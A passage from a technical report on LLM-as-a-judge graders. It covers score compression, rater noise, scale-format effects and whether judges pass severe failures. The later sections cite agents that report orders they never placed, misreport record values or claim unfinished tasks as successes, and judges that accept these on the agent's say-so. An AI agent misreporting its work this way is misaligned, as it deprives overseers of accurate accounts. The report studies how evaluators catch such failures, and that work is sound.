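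The definition of a true score adds another assumption. If all raters reward length, that habit counts as part of the true score, not as error, so the models' weaker response to length looks like a fault in the models. Uto gives a related warning that averaging more ratings doesn't remove biases the raters share.

With the published reliability, the straight-line calculation also roughly divides the two-point gap at the top by cause. About 0.8 points come from rater error. Another 0.4 to 0.6 come from narrow use of the scale, depending on the order in which one removes the causes. The remaining 0.6 to 0.9 come from weak discrimination, meaning that the models often don't give their highest scores to the essays the raters would consider best. Stretching the scores could recover the part due to narrow use of the scale, but it can't correct weak discrimination because it doesn't change how the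 models rank the essays.

The size of the artefact varies greatly between collections. Uto estimates the reliability of a two-rater average at about 0.86 for the original ASAP essays, but only 0.67 for ELLIPSE, which contains essays by English learners. A perfect grader would have a slope of 0.86 on the first and 0.67 on the second, so comparing raw slopes across collections is misleading.

### Two questions with different answers

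A score slope shows how a grader's average score changes with the human score. Someone reading a grader's report usually wants the reverse, such as what human score to expect when the grader gives a 2. Each score a grader gives can exactly match the average human score of the outputs that receive it, even when the slope shows heavy compression.

In a hypothetical example, people score 40 outputs without error, giving ten a 1, twenty a 3 and ten a 5. Grader E can tell only whether an output is in the weaker or the stronger half.

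| Grader E's score | Outputs people scored 1 | Outputs people scored 3 | Outputs people scored 5 | Average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Human scores average 2 when E gives a 2 and 4 when it gives a 4, so relabelling E's scores could not make it more accurate. But E gives a 2 to every output that deserves a 1 and a 4 to every output that deserves a 5, so its score slope is 0.5.

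E isn't avoiding the ends of the scale out of caution. It can't tell the 1s from half of the 3s, and a 2 is the best single estimate for the mixture. The reverse slope, which is how much the human score rises for each point of grader score, equals the correlation divided by the spread ratio. Multiplying the two slopes gives:

score slope × reverse slope = correlation²

The slope from regressing grader scores on reference scores and the slope from the reverse regression can both equal 1 only if the correlation is perfect. Any grader that makes random errors must therefore look compressed in the first regression or overconfident in the second. If the items it gives a particular score have that same reference score on average, it will look compressed.

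For the median model in the essay result, the reverse slope is 0.53 / 0.62, or about 0.85, so when the model's score rises by a point, the human score rises by slightly less than a point on average. The model's scores are therefore a little too spread out for predicting the human score, even though they cover a much narrower range than the human scores. Raising the score slope to 1 by stretching alone would require a spread ratio of 1.9, which would badly exaggerate the model's high and low scores.

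Random rater error lowers the score slope because it puts outputs in the wrong human-score groups. It doesn't change the reverse slope, because there the analyst groups outputs by the grader's score and the rater errors average out within each group. The reverse slope's weakness is that it depends on the mix of outputs. If there were 200 outputs in the middle instead of 20, and E treated each level as before, the outputs it scored 2 would have an average human score of 2.8, but E's score slope would still be 0.5.

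The first question is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether a grader will recognise a terrible output. E's accurate averages are little help to a user who needs E to give a 1 to the outputs that deserve it.

### Designs that separate the artefact from the fault

The most useful addition to a study is a second independent human score for each output, which Sunkavalli's essay test relied on. When outputs are grouped by the first rater's score, that rater's mistakes flatten the grader's slope and the second rater's slope equally, so dividing one by the other removes the artefact:

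corrected slope = (grader's slope on rater 1) / (rater 2's slope on rater 1)

If the grader's average score rises by 0.33 for each one-point increase in the first rater's score, and the second rater's average rises by 0.745, the corrected slope is 0.33 / 0.745, or 0.44. This method can't detect errors that both raters share.

With more raters per output, a grader can be compared with each person. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) correlates each of 36 people's ratings with the average of everyone else's. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group average more strongly than those of 29 of the people, and about as strongly as the average of two people picked at random. Correlations don't reveal a narrow range of scores, but data of this kind would also give the slope of each person's ratings against the others' average. A grader whose slope is no lower than theirs shows no more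 compression than people do.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared each human rater with the rounded average of the other raters on six collections, and compared four automated graders (three LLM judges and a classifier) with the human labels. On four of the six, the graders' average agreement was higher than the raters'. For whole dialogues, for example, the average QWK was 0.35 for the graders and 0.29 for the raters. The comparison slightly favours the graders, because the labels they are compared with average one more rating. Even so, a low slope on such data would be weak evidence against a grader.

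ELLIPSE gave the opposite result, with an average QWK of 0.18 for the graders and 0.50 for the raters, so rater error can't be the main explanation there. Harshness is probably a large part of the explanation. All five models that Kucia and colleagues tested on ELLIPSE scored the essays 0.66 to 1.57 points below the human average. Random rater errors cancel in an average, so they can't cause that shift. Rounding can cause a smaller one. Rao and Callison-Burch rounded half-way labels up, and 46.8% of their ELLIPSE labels were half-way, which raises the average label by about 0.23 of a level.

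Models trained on the human scores are another useful comparison because they are evaluated against the same noisy labels as the LLM judge. Ormerod and Kehat fine-tuned six models on ASAP 2.0 and reached QWKs of 0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.48 for the median untrained model on essays from that collection. Much better agreement with the labels is clearly possible than the untrained models achieved, although the trained models may have gained some of their advantage by copying raters' habits, such as rewarding length.

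Trained models also compress scores. Training usually rewards small average errors, which encourages a model to hedge by predicting scores nearer the middle when it is unsure, as grader E does. A comparison with a trained model can therefore understate an LLM judge's compression. In Zhang and colleagues' work on clock drawings, GPT-5's slope was close to that of the trained image model, but it is unclear how much of this similarity comes from noisy labels and how much from hedging by both models.

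Zhang and colleagues used balanced sampling, which gives more precise averages at the ends of the scale but doesn't remove regression to the mean, because the drawings that people scored 0 still include some that a rater marked too low. Balancing also changes the spread ratio and the reverse slope, so an analyst who wants to know what a score means in ordinary use has to weight the levels back to their natural frequencies.

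Planting errors avoids the rater's mistakes. A researcher inserts a fault of chosen severity, such as a tenfold dosing error in medical advice, into a sound output and then groups the outputs by inserted fault, so no rating error can put an output in the wrong group. Someone still has to decide how severe each kind of fault is, and planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Including several versions of the same output, with faults ranging from a trivial slip to a dangerous error, reduces the second problem because only the fault changes. If the grader's score barely falls as the fault gets worse, noisy human scores can't be the reason.

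## Why do graders avoid the ends of the scale?

Several mechanisms can narrow a grader's scores, and they probably act together. The strongest experimental evidence concerns the scoring format. Many graders favour particular numbers more than they avoid the ends, and sometimes the favoured number is at an end. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), LLM judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10. Two gpt-oss models used much of the scale, but the scores from two Qwen3 models clustered near 10. A general reluctance to give extreme scores can't explain both results.

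### Caution under uncertainty

A grader that can't tell exactly how good an output is will make smaller errors, on average, if it stays near the middle. Suppose its scores have the same average as the human scores. Its average squared error then depends on only two numbers, the correlation r and the spread ratio s. As a share of the variance of the human scores, the error is:

error = 1 + s² − 2rs = (1 − r²) + (s − r)²

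The first form is the variance of the difference between the two sets of scores. In the second form, 1 − r² is the error that remains whatever range the grader uses, and (s − r)² is the error added when that range is too wide or too narrow. The added error is zero when s equals r, so the best spread ratio equals the correlation. A perfect grader should use the full range that humans use, a grader with no information should give every output the average score, and any grader in between should compress its scores.

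By this standard, the median model in the 1,000-essay study by Rangel and Davalos spread its scores slightly too widely (a spread ratio of 0.62 against a correlation of 0.53). The formula gives an error of 0.727, compared with a minimum of 0.719. Stretching the scores to the full human spread would raise the error to 0.94, nearly as bad as giving every essay the average score (1.00). Error in the human scores doesn't change this conclusion, because allowing for it raises the correlation and the spread ratio by the same factor.

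Three other essay graders had scores that were even more spread out than this standard recommends:

| Study | Grader | Correlation (best spread ratio) | Actual spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and Barbosa | GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Kucia and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, full rubric | about 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Gayed | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Rangel and Davalos | Median of 18 models | 0.53 | 0.62 |

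These figures show that compression can be reasonable, but they don't show that caution caused it. To minimise squared error, a grader needs the average human score and a measure of its own reliability, and the prompt in the 1,000-essay study included neither. A cautious grader given the human average would have scored close to it, but GPT-3.5's scores clustered more than two points below it.

A weaker version of the argument assumes only that the grader has learned roughly how rare the extreme scores are. In the 1,000-essay sample, people gave 62 essays a 5 and ten a 6. A grader using these proportions should rate a 6 as more likely than a 5 only if the evidence in the essay favours a 6 by more than 6.2 to 1. People gave 79 essays a 1 and 267 a 2, so the evidence for a 1 over a 2 has to be stronger than 3.4 to 1. A model may have learned similar proportions from scored essays in its training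 text. A direct test would be to put different proportions in the prompt and see whether the model's use of the end scores changes.

Even the spread that minimises squared error can be wrong for catching failures, because squared error penalises overrating and underrating equally.

### Alignment training

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant through alignment training. This usually combines instruction tuning (training on instructions and good responses) with preference tuning (training on people's choices between responses). Earlier research suggested that alignment training makes a model's writing less varied. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes the scores a model gives less varied in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*.

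They compared four models before and after alignment: Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The models rated machine translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in one English and two Japanese collections, and the difficulty of words in nine languages. Each model scored every item ten times on a scale from 0 to 9, and the average was its final score.

Sato and colleagues measured clumping with kurtosis, which is near zero for a bell curve and high when most values sit close together with a few far away. On English-to-German translations, alignment raised Gemma's kurtosis from 0.27 to 128, Mistral's from 0.41 to 53 and Llama's from 2.5 to 21. The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. The aligned models' scores concentrated near 8, and their distributions looked similar across language pairs even where the human distributions differed.

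The German results are the most extreme. This table counts the comparisons in which each measure rose after alignment, for the translation and grammar tasks:

| Model | Kurtosis rose: translation | Kurtosis rose: grammar | Correlation with human scores rose: both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral | 5 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
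| Qwen2 | 1 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 10 |

Alignment increased clumping in every grammar comparison. On translation, it usually increased clumping for Gemma and Mistral but reduced kurtosis in most of the Llama and Qwen comparisons, sometimes bringing it closer to the human value. For example, Llama's kurtosis on Estonian-to-English translations fell from 0.98 to −1.09, compared with −1.24 for the human scores.

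The aligned models still usually graded better, with higher correlations in 32 of the 40 comparisons. The worst exception was Gemma on the German translations, where the clumping was most severe and the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.08. Across models and datasets, higher kurtosis went with lower correlation (−0.60 on both tasks).

All this is weaker evidence about compression than about clumping, because kurtosis doesn't depend on how wide a range the scores cover. In the five-output example at the start of the report, the human scores of 1 to 5 have a kurtosis of −1.3 and grader B's compressed scores have −1.75, so by this measure B looks less biased than the human graders.

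The unaligned models are also a poor baseline. Sato and colleagues suggest that their scores may have varied because the models followed instructions badly and produced nearly random numbers. Averages of ten nearly random numbers form roughly a bell curve, so their kurtosis would be close to zero even if the model ignored the text.

Sato and colleagues then tried three remedies on the aligned models, using the German translations and the English grammar corrections. They first raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word, number or part of a word). This reduced clumping, but no model graded more accurately than at its default temperature.

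The second remedy, distribution calibration, gives more weight to a sampled score if people use that score more often than the model does. It cut Mistral's kurtosis on the German translations from 53 to 3.4, but the correlation with human scores fell from 0.20 to 0.15. On grammar, Llama's kurtosis fell from 3.5 to 1.0 and its correlation from 0.18 to 0.02. The correlation rose in only four of the eight tests, never by more than 0.05. A grader's scores can therefore be distributed more like human scores while matching them less well on individual outputs.

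Changing the score range worked best, although no range was best for every model. On grammar, a scale of 1 to 5 gave all four models their lowest kurtosis. Compared with the 0–9 scale, it raised Llama's correlation from 0.18 to 0.25 but lowered Qwen's from 0.37 to 0.35. On the German translations, Gemma did better with 1 to 100 than with 0 to 9, but its correlation was still only 0.14. Sato and colleagues call the method heuristic because the best range has to be found by trial and error for each task.

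These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so current graders may behave differently. A newer comparison has the same problem with its baseline. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models, including a 12-billion-parameter pair, for a different purpose. It concludes that base models of this size can't carry out a rubric judgement at all. The comparison therefore can't separate the side effects of the extra training from its main effect, which is to make the model able to judge.

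Rangel and Davalos argue that compression is unlikely to come from one training procedure, because it appeared in every model family they tested. But all of those families consist of models trained to follow instructions, so alignment training in general could still be the cause.

### Habits learned from human raters

People also pull their judgements toward the middle. In *The Central Tendency of Judgment* (1910), the psychologist Harry Hollingworth reported that people judging magnitudes such as length, weight and time overestimated the small items in a series and underestimated the large ones. Igor Douven's *A Bayesian Perspective on Likert Scales and Central Tendency* (2018) suggests that a person using a rating scale has a range of possible answers in mind, some more probable than others, and reports one number to represent them all. If that number is close to the average of the possible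 answers, any doubt will move it away from the end of the scale.

Language models could have absorbed this habit from human ratings in their training text or from the examples used in alignment, but there are reasons to doubt it. Hollingworth's effect depends on the other items in the series, but an LLM judge often scores each output in a separate prompt, with no series to refer to. In the 1,000-essay study, the models used the middle scores more than the human raters did, so copying raters like these would not fully explain the result. Gayed's fine-tuned Gemma 3, which learned directly from human scores, had one of the widest score spreads of any essay grader.

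A controlled test would be to train two copies of a model on the same rated texts, with the extreme ratings moved toward the middle for one copy. If the compression transfers, that copy should also compress its scores on tasks not in the training data.

### The scale, the labels and the rubric

The clearest experiments change only the scoring format. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on many numerical ranges and converted the results to a common scale of 0 to 100. On a 0–5 scale, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of evaluations. That converts to only 80 out of 100, so the same answers appeared much worse.

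Most of the discrepancy came from using a maximum that wasn't a round number. When the scale ran from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of the converted scores differed by more than ten points from those on an ordinary 0–100 scale, compared with 81.5% when it ran from 6.2 to 7.2. The model seems biased toward round numbers near the top of a range, even when they aren't the maximum.

Kim and colleagues found that it helped to tell the model explicitly to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent response. On maths problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores more than ten points away from the 0–5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, and the model gave the maximum 24.2% of the time. The instruction is probably easier to apply when an answer is simply right or wrong.

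The language of the instructions also changed how often GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score. For English answers scored from 0.74 to 1.48, it did so in 33.9% of evaluations with English instructions, 14.3% with Chinese and 38.7% with Japanese.

These tests show that format alone can keep a grader away from the top of a scale. They are less informative about the bottom, because most of the answers were good and the instruction covered only the maximum. GPT-5-mini was also scoring its own answers. Other models varied widely in sensitivity. Moving from the 0–5 scale to the 0.74–1.48 scale changed 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores by more than ten points, but 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

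Smaller models can favour the same digit wherever it falls on the scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had Llama and Qwen2.5 models rate the coherence of news summaries. On a 0–4 scale, the two smaller Qwen models gave 2 the highest raw score among the possible first tokens, while people most often chose 3. On a 2–6 scale, they still tended to give 2, the lowest possible score. Some of those 2s may be unreadable replies, which Fujinuma counted as the lowest score, but that can't explain the result on the 0–4 scale. The preference was weaker in larger models, across sizes from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but did not disappear.

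The Llama models tended to give a 4 on the 2–6 scale, which looks like compression because 4 is the midpoint. The Qwen models tended to give a 2, which looks like harshness. Both patterns could come from the same kind of bias toward particular numbers.

Fujinuma reduced the problem by subtracting part of a small model's preferences from those of a larger one in the same family. This raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rank correlation with human scores from 0.39 to 0.44, which suggests that the two models shared some of the bias.

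Adding points to the scale makes the scores finer, but by much less than the number of added points would imply. When Gondara and colleagues asked three judges for scores from 0 to 100, each used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values. Between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to about 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale. These equivalents are based on how often scores tie, so they don't show whether the judges used more of the range.

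Reordering or relabelling a rubric's levels often changes individual scores without changing the overall distribution much. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou et al., 2025) tested five judges at temperature zero. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. Yet the scores that most judges favoured stayed the same whether the labels were numbers, letters or Roman numerals. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the responses a 5, while GPT-4o favoured 4. Including a sample answer in the prompt had a stronger effect. When the sample was labelled with a score from 1 to 4, several judges' scores moved toward that number.

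Labels may matter more when a high number means something bad. Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, suggests that models associate high numbers with quality, as in five-star reviews, and so understate severity on scales for toxicity or sexism. Padolsey's post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which the same item averaged 1.68 for sexism on a 1–5 scale and 3.17 on an A–E scale where A meant high sexism. The post gives little detail about the method and no human score for the item, so it is unclear whether the higher rating was more accurate.

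Graders may also avoid the extreme levels because rubrics describe them vaguely. Rangel and Davalos suggest that their essay rubric gave models the least guidance at those levels, but they did not test this. Clearer wording isn't always enough. The clock-drawing rubric described both ends of the scale explicitly, and adding scored examples helped GPT-5 at the top but barely at the bottom.

### Turning a distribution into one number

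Before it produces a score, an LLM computes a probability for each possible next token, including each number on the scale. The simplest way to get one score is to take the most likely number. Another way is to average the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Averaging many sampled scores gives roughly the same result.

Suppose a grader on a 1–5 scale gives these probabilities for three outputs:

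| Output | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 | 1.7 |
| Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2 | 2.4 |

X's most likely score is 1, but its mean score is 1.7. If the operator rounds the means to whole numbers, all three outputs get a 2. Averaging pulls scores away from the ends of the scale whenever the grader assigns any probability to other scores. At the bottom end, this happens because there is no score below 1 to balance the chance of a 2 or a 3.

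The unrounded mean, though, keeps information that the most likely score loses. The most likely score is 2 for both Y and Z, although the grader gives Y a 40% chance of being a 1 and Z no chance. An operator who uses means can still flag X and Y by setting the threshold at 2 instead of 1.

This extra detail helps graders choose between responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean score with the most likely score on pairs of responses with a known preference. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and test set. In one test set, GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9. Its most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the mean picked the right response in 72% of those ties.

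Asking the model to reason first removed much of the benefit. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distributions fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, so the mean and the most likely score were often nearly the same. Wang and colleagues also tried a pessimistic rule that takes the 1st percentile of the distribution, which would give X and Y a 1 and Z a 2 in the example above. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rule was more accurate than the most likely score (76.0% against 72.2%) but less accurate than the mean (79.3%). These tests measure how often each method picks the better response, so they don't show which method gives a very bad response the right score.

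*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the whole distribution usually works better than taking one score. Its system combines the distributions of several judges, with weights that change from output to output. Across 16 test settings, the system's rank correlation averaged 0.039 higher than the strongest single judge's. However, a system can rank outputs better and still compress its scores by any amount.

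Averaging several graders' scores narrows the range further. Suppose three graders each match the median essay model, with a spread ratio of 0.62 and a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, and also correlate at 0.53 with one another. Their average has a spread ratio of only about 0.51 because their disagreements partly cancel. Its correlation with the human scores rises to about 0.64, but the score slope stays at 0.33 by the slope identity. The average therefore orders the essays better without widening the gap between bad and good ones. Its spread is also narrower than the least-squares standard, though no single grader's was.

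A median can preserve an extreme score if more than half of the graders give it. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 4 have a mean of 2 but a median of 1. Taking the median doesn't help when most graders avoid the extremes. Rangel and Davalos found that their best single model reached a QWK of 0.604, compared with 0.594 for the median of their three best models and 0.535 for the median of 17 models.

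### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers have begun to trace scoring bias to a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and producing a score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how scores change with irrelevant cues, such as a label naming GPT-4 as the answer's author. In three open models, they found directions in the activations that separated prompts with such cues from prompts without them. Pushing the activations along one of these directions reproduced the biased scores on prompts without cues, and pushing the opposite way restored the original scores on prompts with cues. Pushes of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect.

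*Beyond Scores* (2026) compares Themis, a model trained as a judge, with Llama 3 8B, the model it was built from. The same middle layers contributed most to the rating in both models, with similar strength, so the judge training apparently didn't create that mechanism. Neither study examined compression. Xu and colleagues' method could test for it by looking for a direction that separates outputs a grader scores 1 from equally bad ones it scores 2.

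The format explanation has the best experimental support so far, because Kim and colleagues changed only the range and the instruction about the maximum, and the use of the top score changed as a result. The effect of averaging follows from arithmetic, but it can't explain compression in graders that report their single most likely score. Alignment training increased clumping in some small models, but its effect on the spread ratio is unknown. The caution explanation predicts roughly the right amount of compression in the 1,000-essay study, but it still needs an experiment that changes what the grader knows. The explanation based on human habits has the least evidence.

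## Do graders treat severe failures too lightly?

Automated graders often pass work that should fail, but the evidence doesn't show that they are especially lenient on severe failures. In studies that sort failures by severity, graders usually detect the worst failures more often than the mild ones. Some evidence does suggest that graders' scores fall less than human scores do as errors get worse, but it comes mainly from low-stakes material.

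### Three ways a severe failure can pass

Suppose an AI agent orders ten times the correct dose of a drug, and an LLM judge scores the agent's work from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark. The judge might give the work a 5 because it never compared the dose with the patient's record. It might write in its explanation that the dose is ten times too high but still pass the order. Or it might take off two points, as it would for an untidy note, leaving a 3, which still passes.

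The result is the same each time, but the remedies differ. Showing the patient's record could help a judge that overlooked the dose, but not one that described the error and passed the order anyway. Only the third judge's problem, taking off too few points, resembles compression.

Calling a grader too lenient on severe failures also implies a comparison. A grader that misses 30% of failures at every level of severity may be dangerous, but its weakness is general. To show that a grader is especially lenient on severe failures, a researcher has to vary the severity, keep everything else as similar as possible, and compare the grader's response with a human's or with its own response to milder failures, but few studies do this.

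### Planted errors in medical records

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the most detailed test of detection. The judges assessed AI agents working in MedAgentBench, a simulated health-records system in which agents look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri started with 193 correct task records (137 from agents and 56 scripted) and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error. The eight kinds of error included a tenfold dose error, a skipped laboratory check, a value that contradicts the record, and an order the agent reported but never placed.

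Fixed rules assigned each error to one of four levels of potential harm, from no plausible effect on the patient to permanent harm or death. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. One of them, MedGemma 27B, is Gemma 3 27B with extra medical training.

The main measure is paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty versions flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

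Paired discrimination is 0 for a judge that flags everything, even though its recall is perfect, and 1 for a judge that flags every faulty version and no correct one.

The results depended heavily on what the judges could see. This table gives the averages when the prompt told the judges to check each step:

| What the judge saw | Discrimination when the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changed the answer | Correct work flagged |
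|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Many errors leave no trace in the final answer, because an agent can skip a laboratory check and still report the order in the same words. Judges that saw only the answer flagged 79% of the most harmful errors. All of those errors left the answer unchanged, so the judges could not distinguish them from correct work, and recall was high because the judges flagged so many answers overall.

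The record system's replies helped most with misreported values, because the judge could check the values against them. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered discrimination on those errors by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning made the wrong values look better supported.

When the judges could see everything, discrimination was 0.16 higher for errors at the top level of harm than for the rest (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24). Five of the six judges flagged all 12 top-level errors. This is only weak evidence against special leniency toward severe errors, because nine of the 12 were tenfold overdoses and the judges detected dose errors well in general.

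A fairer comparison is between the nine overdoses and the nine tenfold underdoses, which the rules placed one harm level lower. The published detection rates imply that the six judges together missed four of 54 in each group, so they caught this kind of error equally often at both harm levels. This comparison also depends on the rules ranking harm sensibly, and no clinician had reviewed the levels.

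MedGemma passed four of the nine overdoses and was the only model to miss any. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model of the same size, caught all nine. Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model will catch dangerous medical errors, though nine cases from one model can't show that the training caused the misses.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a discrimination of 0.45 when the judges saw everything. A majority of judges missed 18 errors from the top two levels of harm, all of them misreported values. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction with the record but still passed the work. These nine cases are the clearest evidence that a judge can identify an error without lowering its verdict. The other 31 are harder to interpret because a model's explanation may omit something the model detected.

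Ghafouri also compared the judges with two kinds of automatic rules. MedAgentBench's own grader accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check but caught every other error. A rule-based checker, which had the full record but no reference answers, caught 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Counting errors flagged by either the checker or the majority vote raised the share caught to 97%.

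The combination worked because the checker and the judges missed different errors. The checker caught every skipped laboratory check but none of the 60 wrong clinical codes, all of which the judges' majority vote caught. The vote caught only 35% of the misreported values. The 97% is weak evidence of how often the checker raises false alarms, because the study included only correct records that had passed it. The checker flagged only nine of 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted, all for a laboratory result that the agent never looked up.

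### Unfinished tasks that look finished

The evidence of general leniency is much stronger. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges on 1,019 recorded runs by computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications through the screen. The judges were vision-language models, which read both images and text. Three people labelled each run as a success or failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agent had failed in 57% of the runs.

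Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. Part of the imbalance arises because the runs included more failures than successes. A judge with equal error rates on both would make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection. Adjusting for this reduces the overall ratio to about 2.3 to one, which is still a clear lean toward acceptance.

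The judges differed greatly. The last column below covers failures from a harder set of 284 runs, drawn mostly from those on which the human labellers had disagreed:

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
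| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 erred toward strictness more than leniency, so not every judge was lenient overall, even on this task. But every judge's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

Most of these mistakes seem to happen because the judges miss the failure. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from what the judges saw, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Choosing different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. The judges therefore relied mainly on the agent's account, and an agent that wrongly reported success had a good chance of passing. Failures that appear on the screen were harder to catch than planning mistakes, which appear in the text.

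None of this measures leniency toward severe failures, because forgetting to save a file and deleting the wrong file get the same label. An answer also counted as a failure if the agent hadn't obtained or verified it on the computer, even if it happened to be correct, so some of the accepted failures would have done no harm.

Judges of programming feedback show an even larger imbalance. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback (83.8%). Here too, the results don't separate minor errors in the feedback from advice that would leave the program broken.

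### Defects described but not acted on

A judge can also describe a serious defect and treat it as a strength. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of using LLM judges to review contracts and code. One judge, rating code from 1 to 5, gave a service 4 for robustness although it kept claiming memory without releasing it and would eventually crash under heavy use. A human expert gave it 1. Another program never closed its event subscriptions, so its memory use also kept growing. The judge gave it 4 overall and the expert gave it 2.

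A third program had production passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as "defensive". Asking this judge to look more carefully would probably not help, because it had already found the relevant code and misjudged its effect.

Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. The judge also seems to have been too generous to code in general. In an early version, an automatic optimiser deleted the judge's rubric, and the scoring software then recorded a 3 for everything. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so a constant 3 was slightly more accurate than the judge's scores, which were mostly 4s and 5s.

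Wahi added rules that capped the score of any code with a memory leak or an unclosed subscription. Exact agreement with the reference scores stayed at 46.3% after the memory-leak rule and fell to 42.6% after the subscription rule. Making the judge write its explanation before its score, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. These figures cover all 54 code directories in the test, so they don't show whether the caps lowered the scores of the few programs with these faults. People supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the directories, and another model, tuned to match those human scores, supplied the rest.

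The same report also includes a verdict that was too harsh. A contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, along with a stray semicolon. An agent correctly flagged the illegal term, but the judge failed its work for not flagging the semicolon. This mistake came from the same confusion about which defects matter as the lenient ones.

A severe failure can pass an evaluation even when the judge works correctly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's quality gate, the pass/fail check that can block a faulty version, reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The gate's recall was therefore zero, which looks like extreme leniency.

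The judge's notes suggest a different cause. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes led the gate to fail a conversation, because the developers had not connected the notes to the gate. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

The judge's scoring form made the problem worse, because its only categories were the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart under brand voice. In one test scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge also filed cases like this under brand voice.

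This study therefore doesn't show that the judge was lenient. It doesn't establish the judge's recall either, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword instead of matching each one to a human-confirmed defect. That recall would have mattered if the judge had been connected to the gate.

### Graders that flag too much

Some graders are far stricter than people, including on safety. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested whether AI models give overconfident medical answers when important information is missing. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, flagged 44% of 120 sampled responses as unsafe, while three physicians, by majority verdict, flagged 6.7%.

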